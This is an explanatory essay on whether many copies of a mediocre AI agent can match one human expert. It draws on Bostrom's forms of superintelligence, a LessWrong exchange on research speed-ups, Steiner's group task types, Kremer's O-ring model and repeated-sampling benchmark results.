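# Whether many copies of a mediocre AI agent can match one expert

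## What it would mean for many copies to match one expert

A company that can run one AI agent can run a thousand, as long as it pays for the computers. In contrast, finding and training a thousandth human employee takes about as much work as finding and training the first. This raises the question of whether many mediocre agents working on the same job can match one human expert. The answer depends on the job and on what "match" means.

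Take a hospital whose booking software loses an appointment every few weeks, for reasons nobody understands. The hospital can hire an engineer with fifteen years' experience of such systems, or it can run 1,000 copies of an AI agent that is clearly worse than the engineer at finding faults. Suppose the engineer needs one working day and repairs the fault nine times in ten. Suppose one copy needs an hour and proposes a correct repair 2% of the time. (The figures are only illustrative.)

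### Basic terms

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on text and other data. Most current models read and write in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A line of computer code is about ten tokens. An agent is a model with software that lets it act, so it can run a program, look at the result and choose the next step.

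A copy is one running instance of a model. Copies of a model share the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and blind spots. Their outputs can still differ because the software usually picks each token partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem can go differently from the first.

The single-attempt success rate is the share of attempts in which one copy, working alone, gets the job right. An agent is mediocre at a job when this rate is clearly below an expert's. The label applies only to that job, so the same agent can be mediocre at repairing booking software and excellent at translating the manual. A checker is anything that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, such as a set of automatic tests, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, or a skilled reviewer.

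### Four meanings of "match"

The hospital might care about the hardest problem that each side can solve. At a 2% success rate, about twenty of the 1,000 proposed repairs should be correct, so the copies have solved the problem in the sense that a correct repair is somewhere among their proposals. They might even repair a fault that the engineer could not. But an average of 2% could mean either that each copy has a small chance of repairing this particular fault, or that the agent always repairs one kind of fault in fifty and never repairs the rest. In the second case, all 1,000 copies will most likely fail.

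Reliability, by contrast, is how often the repair that the hospital installs is correct. The engineer's repair is correct 90% of the time. The copies produce about 980 wrong repairs along with the twenty good ones, and somebody has to choose among them. If the staff can make the software lose an appointment on demand, an automatic test will find the good repairs and the copies will beat the engineer. If the fault appears only every few weeks, there is no quick test, and a repair drawn at random from the same copies is correct 2% of the time.

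The copies all finish within the hour, sooner than the engineer, because each attempts the whole job separately. In a job where every step has to wait for the one before, extra copies save little or no time. If a person also has to read all the repairs at ten minutes each, the reading alone takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks, compared with the engineer's one day.

Lowering the cost can lengthen the wait. If an hour of one copy costs a dollar and the engineer charges a thousand dollars a day, the two options cost the same. With an automatic test, though, the hospital could run a single copy repeatedly and stop at the first repair that passes. This needs fifty attempts on average, so it would cost about fifty dollars but take about two days. The hospital can therefore use the copies to match the engineer's speed or to spend less, and it has to choose between these goals before anyone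 can judge whether the copies are good enough.

### How copies differ from junior staff

A mediocre agent has some advantages over the junior employee it is often compared to. Copies need no sleep, and they cost little enough that a manager can throw away most of their work. A manager can also brief one copy and then fork it, which means starting many new copies that each have everything the first one has read about the job. The members of a human team have to be briefed one at a time. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the book gives another advantage: duplicates could have well-aligned goals, whereas people in an organisation often want different things.

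The copies are worse off than a thousand junior engineers in another respect, because they all start with the same knowledge. The engineers went to different schools and made different mistakes on earlier jobs, so one of them may know the odd fact that explains the lost appointments. The software engineer Steve Newman, posting as snewman, raised this point on the forum LessWrong in reply to a post that imagined 1.6 million copies of one advanced model. He compared them to "1.6 million identical twins" who might all share certain weaknesses. Different instructions can lead copies to try different approaches, but they can't give one copy knowledge that the model never had. How much the shared errors matter depends on how the copies' answers are used.

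### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book contains an earlier form of the question. He distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and is strongest on tasks that split into parts its members can do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice at any speed, much as people can do things that other animals can't. The reading group's notes compare these to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

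AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closer to being a collective superintelligence than anything else that exists, but that Bostrom had in mind hypothetical systems with far greater abilities than any group of people has today. A thousand copies that match one engineer would fall far short of that. Still, the hospital faces the same trade-off between quality and numbers on a small scale. The engineer's advantage over the agent is mostly in quality, and copying the agent only adds numbers.

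*Superintelligence 5* compares ten people with one person who works ten times faster. The fast person finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the usual time, while ten ordinary people find it only a bit sooner than one would. The group needs a task that can be divided, has to communicate more, and can't finish any single piece as quickly. On this reasoning, a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, except possibly tasks that benefit from the varied knowledge and approaches people in a group often have. Copies of one model mostly lack that variety, so 1,000 copies should make a weaker collective than 1,000 people of the same individual skill.

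Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach" even though they differ in what they can do directly. A big enough collective might, for instance, spend years designing a cleverer system. That is little help to a hospital that wants its software repaired this week, so direct reach is what matters for a given job.

### The LessWrong exchange

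In *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, Newman (2025) asked how soon AI could replace people in almost all economic activity. In January 2025, commenters on the later LessWrong version, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, expressed two opposing intuitions about copies. They were discussing the narrower question of whether AI could multiply the labour of an AI company's researchers by ten, as if each of them worked ten times faster.

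Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought a tenfold speed-up was plausible even if AI did only fairly banal work, such as writing software, debugging experiments and checking them before launch, as long as it worked extremely fast and cheaply. Greenblatt asked readers to imagine junior hires who are nearly free, work ten times faster and at all hours, and can be copied as many times as one likes.

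Newman, a software engineer for 35 years, doubted that a senior person could direct many less capable workers without being overwhelmed by assigning tasks and evaluating the results. Newman had often found managing junior developers more work than doing the job alone, because even competent people didn't understand the situation well enough to make good choices. Newman could not recall being sole technical lead of a team that was more than about five times as productive as Newman working alone, even when many of its members were quite senior. On this view, the worker's taste, judgement and grasp of context limit how much can be delegated. Newman also worried that a senior who delegates everything stops getting the hands-on experience that good judgement depends on.

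Greenblatt's experience was similar, but Greenblatt thought copies would change the trade-off. A tenfold gain in speed justifies a lot of extra hassle. A month spent training one worker would amount to ten months for a worker running at that speed, and the manager could then copy the trained worker. Greenblatt also argued that "quantity can be a quality of its own", because with a vast supply of labour the person in charge can be much pickier and can make the workers do far more to understand what is going on.

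As with the hospital's pile of repairs, being picky takes little of the senior person's time when a test can reject bad work, but far too much when they have to read everything. Greenblatt suggests that the copies put in the extra effort themselves. This takes some of the burden off the senior person, but it only works if the copies can recognise good work that they rarely produce.

Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, put even more weight on judgement. Ruthenis argued that AI research advances when senior people pick the right idea from many and commit to it, and that faster engineering might double the output of research labour but would not increase it tenfold. Ruthenis added that if AI companies needed much more mid-level labour, they could already have hired it. Greenblatt replied that nobody can hire engineers who work for nearly nothing at ten times human speed, which seems right. But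 Greenblatt also withdrew the word "junior" and asked readers to picture the median engineer at an AI company, or someone a bit better. This is a large concession, because such an engineer may be mediocre next to a top researcher but doesn't need constant supervision, so the tenfold claim now depends partly on the quality of each worker.

Ruthenis and Nathan Helm-Burger, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, disagreed about whether filtering mediocre work is worth the effort. Ruthenis expected a median researcher sent to search the literature to miss great ideas and bring back "slop", so it would be quicker for a senior researcher to skim the papers personally. Helm-Burger agreed that the research directions AI models proposed were mostly bad, but thought asking for them was worthwhile because they were quick and cheap to produce and didn't take too much effort to filter.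 Helm-Burger also objected to comparing models to junior staff, since models are far better than juniors at some things and pathetically bad at others.

A worker with such uneven skills doesn't have to match the expert at every part of the job. Newman had assumed that a tenfold gain would require AI to automate at least 90% of what researchers do. Greenblatt replied with a case in which two lines of research are about equally promising, and AI speeds up the first thirtyfold but is useless for the second. If the researchers all move to the first line, the total gain could exceed tenfold, depending on how quickly returns diminish. Greenblatt guessed that such shifts make about a twofold difference in practice. They are only possible where another route leads to the same result, and the hospital, which has one particular fault to repair, may not have another route.

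Copies also compete with the expert for other resources. One commenter asked whether many unreliable researchers with one good chip each would get more out of those chips than a few top researchers with tens of thousands to themselves. The commenter also calculated that if staff spend half their time writing code and half waiting for experiments, writing code ten times faster raises their output by only about 80%. Greenblatt accepted the point but expected people to rearrange their work to wait less.

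None of this has been measured. Newman's factor of five is one engineer's recollection, and Greenblatt's factor of ten began as what Greenblatt called an intuition pump. Agents have also become far more capable since January 2025, so they are now mediocre at fewer jobs. The disagreement still applies to the remaining jobs, because it is about whether directing agents and filtering their weak work takes less of an expert's time than doing the work.

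### Why the question matters for policy

Some proposals for regulating AI judge each system by its own skill. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of top human experts. Under the scheme in its *Executive summary*, developers of systems that combine all three would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm even without fault, while more limited systems would qualify for gentler treatment. A mediocre agent would get the gentler treatment. But limiting each system's skill limits what AI can do in total only if many copies together are not much more skilled than one. Aguirre also proposes a cap on the computing speed of running systems, starting at 10^20 operations per second. By Aguirre's rough estimate, a model needs only 10^15 to 10^16 operations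 per second to handle text at human speed, so between 10,000 and 100,000 such copies would fit under the cap. How tight that limit is depends on what so many copies can do together.

### The order of an assessment

Judging whether many copies can match an expert at a particular job starts with choosing the measure on which to compare them. The next step is to work out how the job combines the work of its parts, and whether anyone can recognise a right answer without spending too much time or money. The estimate then has to allow for errors that the copies share and for the effort of coordinating them. The whole attempt can fail if one part of the job depends on a single insight, so it is worth looking for such parts before paying for a trial. The last step is to measure how many copies it takes to equal the expert and calculate what they cost.

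## How the job combines the work of its parts

Every group task has a rule for combining the members' contributions into one result. Ten people shovelling snow clear about ten times as much as one, but a roped climbing team moves no faster than its slowest member. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), the psychologist Ivan Steiner related what a group accomplishes to the nature of its task and to its members' resources, motivation and coordination. His 1972 book, *Group Process and Productivity*, sorted tasks into five types by their combination rule. Steiner was writing about small groups of people, but the rules are mostly arithmetic, so they also apply to copies of an AI agent.

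### Steiner's five types

In the formulas below, N is the number of members, x₁ to x_N are their contributions, and Y is the group's result.

On an additive task, such as shovelling snow, the result is the sum of the workers' outputs, Y = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N. It grows in proportion to the number of workers, N, so five mediocre workers match an expert who clears five times as much snow as one of them.

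On a disjunctive task, the group's result is that of its best member, Y = max(x₁, …, x_N). A quiz team that hands in one answer per question needs only one member who knows it. If each member succeeds independently with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the group succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows. For the hospital's booking fault, where one copy succeeds 2% of the time, 114 copies would reach the engineer's 90%, assuming that the attempts are independent and that somebody can pick out the correct repair.

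Adding copies helps much less when work varies in quality instead of being right or wrong. If the quality of an agent's drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten drafts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the drafts vary) above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. An expert whose usual draft is four standard deviations above the agent's mean would normally beat the best of 1,000.

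On a conjunctive task, such as climbing on a shared rope, the group does only as well as its worst member: Y = min(x₁, …, x_N). If every member has to get a separate part right, and each does so independently with probability p, the group succeeds with probability p^N, so each extra member lowers its chances. According to *Task performance*, a set of University of Oregon lecture notes, matching members to parts can help if the task is divisible. For instance, a manager could give the easiest parts to copies and the hardest to an expert.

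In a compensatory task, the result is the average of the members' contributions, Y = (x₁ + … + x_N)/N. A crowd might estimate the weight of an animal this way. If the members' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so the average of a hundred guesses typically has a tenth of the error of a single guess. An error b that all the members share remains however large N is, and the expected squared error is b² + σ²/N. Copies of one model share much of their error, and *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports that averaging their estimates reduced the error by only about 6%.

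On a discretionary task, the group chooses its own rule for combining its members' work, Y = f(x₁, …, x_N). A hiring committee can average its members' scores, take a vote or let the chair decide. The effect of a larger N depends on the rule chosen. People often do well to defer to the colleague who knows most about the matter, but a team of copies can't do this because they all know the same things.

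The table gives examples for the four types with a fixed rule, assuming that the members are equally skilled and their errors are independent.

| Type | What the figures measure | 1 member | 10 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Driveways cleared in an hour, at one each | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Disjunctive | Chance that at least one succeeds, at 2% each | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| Conjunctive | Chance that all succeed, at 98% each | 98% | 82% | 13% |
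| Compensatory | Typical error of the average, at 10 kg each | 10 kg | 3.2 kg | 1 kg |

### Rope pulling and lost effort

The formulas give what Steiner called potential productivity. Real groups usually achieve less, and he called the difference process loss. It can come from poor coordination or from members trying less hard than they would alone.

The best-known measurements are of people pulling on a rope, which is an additive task. Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, collected them in the 1880s while comparing ways to push or pull a load. For decades psychologists relied on a short summary from 1927, until *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described the original article. In the 1927 summary, people pulled at 93% of their individual ability in pairs, 85% in threes and 49% in groups of eight, so eight people together pulled about as hard as four pulling separately.

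Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) repeated the experiment in *The Ringelmann Effect* with 102 male students in 17 groups of six. The students pulled a rope attached to a wooden frame, alone and in groups of two to six, with footrests to stop them slipping and an electronic gauge to record the force. The average student pulled at 91% of individual strength in pairs, 82% in threes and 78% in sixes. The loss mostly levelled off after three people, unlike in Ringelmann's figures. Ingham and colleagues suggested that their apparatus and strict commands had removed some of the mechanical problems that Ringelmann's workers faced.

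A further experiment separated effort from coordination. Each of 36 blindfolded students pulled alone while believing that up to five others were pulling too. The experimenters' assistants posed as the others by swaying the rope slightly and making noises of exertion. The students pulled at 85% of their full strength when they thought they were in a group of three, and 86% in a supposed group of six. As they had nobody to coordinate with, the loss must have come from reduced effort. The two experiments used slightly different procedures, so comparing them is only approximate, but it suggests that reduced effort caused about 14 of the 22 percentage points lost in groups of six, whereas Ringelmann had mainly blamed coordination.

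The total output of many copies should stay closer to the sum of their individual outputs than a human team's does. A copy that works on its own part without knowing about the others can't reduce its effort because of them, and copies translating separate documents have almost nothing to coordinate.

But a job can be additive on one measure and not on another. Ingham and colleagues cite a report of a canoe with 24 paddlers on Berlin's Wannsee lake that went no faster than a canoe with eight. In the Olympic Games from 1952 to 1964, rowing eights were on average only 23% faster than coxed pairs, with four times as many rowers. More rowers add force, but they also need a bigger boat. Someone who uses many copies to finish a job sooner should therefore check that the time falls, not only that the amount of work rises.

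### When one right member is enough

The formula for disjunctive tasks was in use before Steiner. *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems* (Lorge and Solomon, 1955) applied it to an experiment from about twenty years earlier. Shaw had given three puzzles to 21 individuals and five groups of four. Two puzzles involved ferrying people across a river under restrictions, and the third involved moving a stack of discs. The groups did much better than the individuals, and Shaw credited the way members discussed and corrected each other's ideas. Lorge and Solomon asked whether the groups had simply been more likely to contain somebody who could solve the puzzle.

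On the puzzle about three jealous husbands and their wives, 3 of the 21 individuals (14%) succeeded. From that rate, the formula predicts that 46% of four-person groups will succeed, and three of the five groups (60%) did. On the disc puzzle, the prediction was 33%, and two of the five groups (40%) succeeded. Chance could easily explain both differences. The formula failed on the remaining puzzle, which three of the groups solved but none of the individuals did. These results are weak evidence either way, because each group changes the success rate by twenty percentage points, and one person in ten may be able to solve a puzzle that none of 21 people solved.

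Lorge and Solomon also proposed a version for problems with several stages, in which different members can supply different stages. In the puzzle about the husbands, the hard part is to realise that a boat with room for three should carry only one couple, and the rest is routine. If a problem has s independent stages and one person completes stage j with probability P_j, a group of k people succeeds with probability

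[1 − (1 − P₁)^k] × [1 − (1 − P₂)^k] × … × [1 − (1 − P_s)^k].

Lorge and Solomon also considered a case in which people who can do one stage are more likely to be able to do the other. If 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second and 55% neither, then 61% of four-person groups should succeed. About 13 percentage points of that come from groups in which no single member could have solved the puzzle. They chose the percentages to fit Shaw's result, so the close match doesn't confirm the theory, but the example shows how members can do more together than the best of them could alone.

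Copies of one agent can use the same method. Suppose an agent gets each of two stages right 30% of the time. It gets both right in 9% of complete attempts, so four separate attempts have a 31% chance of at least one success. If four copies instead all try the first stage, pass on a correct result, and then all try the second, their chance rises to 58%. To do this, they need a way to recognise a correct first stage, which they wouldn't need if they only submitted complete answers.

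Discussion can also make a group do worse than the formula predicts. Hoppe's *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving* tested the Lorge–Solomon model and found that it could explain the cases where groups outperformed individuals. But pairs often did worse than the model predicted, apparently because one person dominated the work regardless of ability.

Later experiments did find groups that beat the best individuals. Laughlin, Hatch and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave students a code in which ten letters stood for ten numbers. On each trial they proposed a sum in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed at the code, and learned whether they were right. There were 760 students, according to The Psychologist. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number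 of individuals working separately, and proposed more complex equations. Pairs did worse than the larger groups, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, also found that groups of three beat the best individuals at puzzles in which letters stand for digits.

In such puzzles, a person who didn't think of a good idea can still recognise it. Suppose ten letters stand for the digits 0 to 9, a group asks for D + G, and the answer is AB. Then A must be 1, because two different digits add up to at most 17. Anyone who missed this can check it in seconds once somebody points it out, so the group keeps the idea and builds on it. In ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, Laughlin attributes the groups' success to their ability to adopt correct responses, reject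 wrong ones and process information effectively.

Groups do less well when nobody can prove that an answer is right. In the *Collective Versus Individual Induction* experiment, people had to infer a hidden rule from evidence. Four-person groups were only as good as the second-best of four individuals at finding correct rules, but they were as good as the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. A likely reason is that a single example can refute a rule, but several rules may fit all the examples so far, so a member who has found the right one can't show that the others are wrong.

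A good idea from one copy is therefore of little use to the team unless the other copies can recognise it. The human results also don't show that a group of any size can match an expert. Laughlin's groups beat the best of up to five fellow students, not a professional codebreaker, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

### The economists' case against replacing quality with quantity

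Some economists assume that no number of weaker workers can replace a better one. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production as a set of tasks in which any one mistake can ruin the product. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned at the temperature on launch day.

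In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and q is the share of the product's value that survives when a given worker does one of them. In the simplest case, q is the probability that the worker makes no mistake. If mistakes are independent, the whole product is good with probability q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n, or qⁿ if the workers are equally skilled. Kremer multiplies this by the value of a perfect product and by a term for capital, which isn't needed here.

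Suppose a product takes twenty steps, and an expert gets each step right 99% of the time and a mediocre agent 90%. The expert's product works with probability 0.99^20, or 82%, and the agent's with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. A gap of nine percentage points per step becomes a gap of seventy for the whole product. The value of one worker's skill also depends on how skilled the others are. Replacing a mediocre agent with an expert on one step adds about seven points if experts do the other nineteen steps, but only about one point if mediocre agents do them. Kremer uses this to explain why firms tend to employ people of similar skill together.

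Kremer's model assumes, rather than shows, that numbers can't replace skill. It rules out replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones within a single production chain, but firms can still run as many chains as they like. A thousand chains of mediocre agents would therefore produce about 120 good products and 880 bad ones, and the good ones would be worth a lot to anyone who could identify them.

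Kremer supports the model with facts about wages and trade. For example, secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, which fits the model's assumption that a mistake does more damage when one's colleagues are highly skilled. Kremer acknowledges that each fact could have other causes. Even if the model is right about much of the economy, it needn't describe every job. In *O-ring and foolproof sectors*, Collins explains a variant by the economist Jones, who adds a "foolproof" sector of jobs such as cleaning and gardening. Low skill makes this work slower but doesn't ruin the product, so a couple of low-skill workers can replace a high-skill one, whereas no number of them can do so in the O-ring sector.

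The economist Sherwin Rosen had given a related account in his 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars*. Rosen wanted to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason is that lesser talent is often a poor substitute for greater talent, so an audience wouldn't accept several mediocre concerts in place of one excellent one. The other is that a star can serve a huge market at little extra cost, for instance by selling recordings.

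High pay for stars doesn't by itself show that many lesser workers can't replace one. Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's model doesn't require lesser talent to be a poor substitute, because total earnings can rise steeply with talent just because talented people produce more. But Rosen's point about recordings matters for AI agents, because once an expert has written an excellent program, anyone can duplicate it almost for free, and users will have little interest in a thousand worse ones. Many copies of a mediocre agent have a better chance of matching an expert at work that somebody has to do anew for each customer, such as repairing one hospital's software.

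### What changes when failed steps can be repeated

Kremer's result depends on two assumptions that often fail for AI agents. Each step gets only one worker, which Kremer says is for simplicity, and nobody redoes a failed step. If a checker can test each step, and up to r copies can attempt it, the step fails only when all r attempts fail. The probability that the whole product works is then

[1 − (1 − q)^r]^n.

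This is the Lorge–Solomon formula for a problem with n equally hard stages. In the twenty-step example, the mediocre agent completes the whole job 12% of the time with one attempt per step. With two attempts, its success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, and it completes the job 82% of the time, the same as the expert with one attempt per step. With three attempts, it completes the job 98% of the time.

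Repeating steps also adds little work if a tester can check each step before the next one begins. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time needs about 1.1 attempts per step on average, or 22 for a product with twenty steps. If a tester can only try the finished product, the agent has to start over after every failure, and it performs about 165 steps on average. For a product with fifty steps, the averages are about 56 with early testing and 9,700 without it.

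Three things can spoil this result. First, the checker may miss mistakes. Even with unlimited retries, the twenty-step product has only a 34% chance of working if the checker catches half the mistakes, and an 80% chance if it catches nine in ten. Second, a failed step may do irreversible damage, such as deleting the only copy of a database. Third, the attempts may not be independent. If the model lacks the knowledge for one of the steps, every copy will fail at that step and the product won't work.

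In one version of the model in Kremer's article, workers can spot mistakes between stages but can't repair them. The example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. Kremer shows that the most skilled workers should take the last stages, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. By the same reasoning, a firm with one expert and many copies could assign the early stages to the copies and the last ones to the expert.

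### Sorting the parts of a software product

Most jobs mix several types. Suppose the hospital decides to replace its booking software and wants the replacement to be safe and well tested. The table below lists some of the parts of that job with their combination rules. The last column is for an agent that is mediocre at that part.

| Part of the job | Combination rule | Gain from many copies |
|---|---|---|
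| Translating hundreds of help pages | Additive | Large: twice as many copies finish in about half the time |
| Repairing a fault that a test can reproduce | Disjunctive | Large, if the agent has some chance of finding the repair |
| Finding security holes | Disjunctive for each hole | Large at first, then smaller as copies report the same holes |
| Keeping every component free of serious mistakes | Conjunctive | None without checks, but large if copies can test and redo each component |
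| Estimating bookings on the busiest day | Compensatory | Small, because averaging leaves the shared error |
| Choosing the overall design | Discretionary | Small, unless somebody can tell which proposal is best |

Security appears twice in the table because one copy is enough to find a given hole, but the product is safe only if no serious hole is left. The job as a whole also needs every part to work, since a booking system that loses appointments fails even if its translations are excellent. The hospital could save a lot of time by using copies for most of the parts in the table and still need an expert for the design.

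The rules in the middle column aren't fixed. Fortuna and Bertalanič sort common AI tests by Steiner's types, but stress that the sorting describes how a system combines the work, not a property of the test. For example, they class one set of programming tasks as disjunctive, but class SWE-bench, a set of faults from real software projects, as conjunctive when a team treats it as a strict sequence of steps.

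The hospital can therefore sometimes change a part to suit the copies. It can divide the software into components that each have their own tests, so that a mistake means repeating one step instead of losing the whole product. It can also pay the engineer to write a test that reproduces a rare fault on demand. If writing the test takes as long as repairing the fault, the test is worthwhile only when the hospital expects more faults of the same kind.

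## Repeated attempts when answers can be checked

On a disjunctive job, one right answer is enough if someone can identify it. The simplest way to use many copies is to have each attempt the whole job separately and let a checker choose among the results. How well this works depends on how often at least one copy succeeds and how reliably the checker identifies a right answer.

### How coverage grows with the number of attempts

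Coverage, also written pass@N, is the share of problems that at least one of N attempts solves. If every attempt at every problem succeeds with the same probability p, coverage follows the formula for disjunctive tasks, 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Most sets of problems mix easy and hard ones. If p_k is the chance of solving problem k in one attempt, coverage after N attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_k)^N over all the problems. This can be far lower than if every problem had the same p_k, even when the mean is the same. An agent with a 5% chance of solving each problem covers about 92% of them in fifty attempts. An agent with a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest has the same mean, but it covers just under 50% in fifty attempts and can never exceed 50%. Fortuna and Bertalanič show that coverage can't rise above the share of problems for which p_k is greater than zero, so adding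 copies doesn't help with problems that every copy is unable to solve.

Real problems often look more like the second case. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at 128 competition problems from the MATH test. The model's attempts succeeded 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

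Each failure is also evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that each copy has a 2% chance of repairing its booking fault and that no copy can repair it. After 150 failures, the chance that more attempts could help has dropped from 50% to about 5%, so the hospital should call the engineer.

Huang (2026), in *The Retry Tax*, calculated how this affects the number of attempts needed per completed task. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. The first round of attempts completes 50% of the tasks, at two attempts per completion. Nine in ten of the remaining tasks are hard, so a second round completes only another 9% of the total, at 5.6 attempts per completion. If every task had a 50% chance, the second round would take two attempts per completion, like the first.

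Huang then used records of an agent running the model GPT-5 on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the share of repaired faults from 59.7% to 70.0%. A repair cost about $0.70 in the first round, but each additional repair cost about $3 in the second, $7 in the third and $10 in the fourth.

### The *Large Language Monkeys* experiments

Much of the interest in repeated attempts goes back to Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a fairly weak coding model, up to 250 separate attempts at each fault in SWE-bench Lite, a set of easier software faults. It repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, repaired 43% with one attempt.

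The gains were even larger for some weaker models. Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But the Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

The 56% includes every fault for which at least one of the 250 attempts passed the project's tests, so it is what the model could achieve if those tests were used to check its attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that people rarely have ready-made tests for new software work.

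Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows a simple curve,

c ≈ exp(aN^b),

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the problems. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite results has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage for five attempts, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. For 2,500 attempts it predicts 70%, so ten times as much work would reduce the share of unrepaired faults only from 44% to 30%.

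Improvement is this slow even though the chance of failing at any single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this by the spread of difficulty across problems. If p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing all N attempts, (1 − p)^N, is 1/(N + 1), so a tenth of the problems are unsolved after nine attempts and a hundredth after 99. The model solves the easy problems quickly, and the unsolved share then depends on the few with tiny values of p. The paper proves that this share falls in proportion to N^(−β) when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(β−1), and (under mild conditions) only then. The more very hard problems there are, the smaller β is and the less each extra attempt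 helps.

Extending these curves far beyond the data is risky because they all eventually approach 100%. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the share it solves will level off below that.

### Small models with many attempts against large models with one

A weak model that needs hundreds of attempts to overtake a strong one may cost more to run. Brown and colleagues gave versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights the same number of arithmetic operations. The small model always had higher coverage on two sets of mathematical word problems and a set of formal proofs, while the large one was almost always better at programming contests. At the prices of the time, five attempts at every SWE-bench Lite fault with the DeepSeek model cost $11. One attempt at each with GPT-4o cost $39 and repaired fewer faults (24.0%).

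Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argued that counting only arithmetic makes small models look better than they are. A chip also spends time fetching data from memory, including a stored record of the text so far, and small models have large records for their size. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 more for the record of a 32,000-token text, while a model about fifty times larger needs only 8 for a record of the same length. With memory included, they found that money was better spent on moving to a larger Qwen3 model until it reached about 14 billion weights, and on more attempts above that size.

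The conclusion is different for short answers on a computer with a single user. Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, gave a model with 7 billion weights eight simultaneous attempts at each programming task and used tests to choose one answer. It did about as well as a single attempt by a model with 32 billion weights on one set of tasks and better on three others. It was also 1.3 to 5.9 times faster. A chip that serves one user spends most of its time loading weights from memory, which leaves computing capacity unused. Simultaneous attempts can share each load and use that capacity, so they add little time. In a busy data centre, other users' requests already use the capacity, so extra attempts add more.

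Two other comparisons tested agents on longer tasks. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested small models on tasks done by typing commands, such as configuring a server. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 53 tasks from a large project for running AI models. The table shows some of the results.

| Work | Weaker model, several attempts | Stronger model, one attempt | What counts as success |
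|---|---|---|---|
| Programs using existing code libraries (Galanti and colleagues) | 62.7% with 8 | 56.6% | Tests choose one answer, and it is right |
| Programming-contest problems (Galanti and colleagues) | 27.5% with 8 | 27.1% | Tests choose one answer, and it is right |
| Command-line tasks, easier set (Suvarna and colleagues) | 84.0% with 32 | 72.8% | Any attempt is right |
| Command-line tasks, harder set (Suvarna and colleagues) | 61.8% with 32 | 62.3% | Any attempt is right |
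| Work on AI-serving software (Williams and colleagues) | 74% with 3 | 75% | Any attempt is right |

In the last row, the weaker model is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which solved 55% of the tasks with one attempt at each, at $0.69 per attempt. For anyone who already has the tests, three attempts cost about $2, compared with $17.40 for one by Claude Opus 5 and $12.26 for one by GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored the same.

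Several attempts help most when the weaker model can solve the same problems as the stronger one, only less reliably. On the tasks in the first row, Galanti and colleagues found that the gap between their two models shrank from 8.7 percentage points with one attempt each to 1.4 with fifty. On the contest problems in the second row, the gap was still 5.7 points after fifty attempts. In a further experiment, 500 attempts produced no correct answer for 57% of the contest problems.

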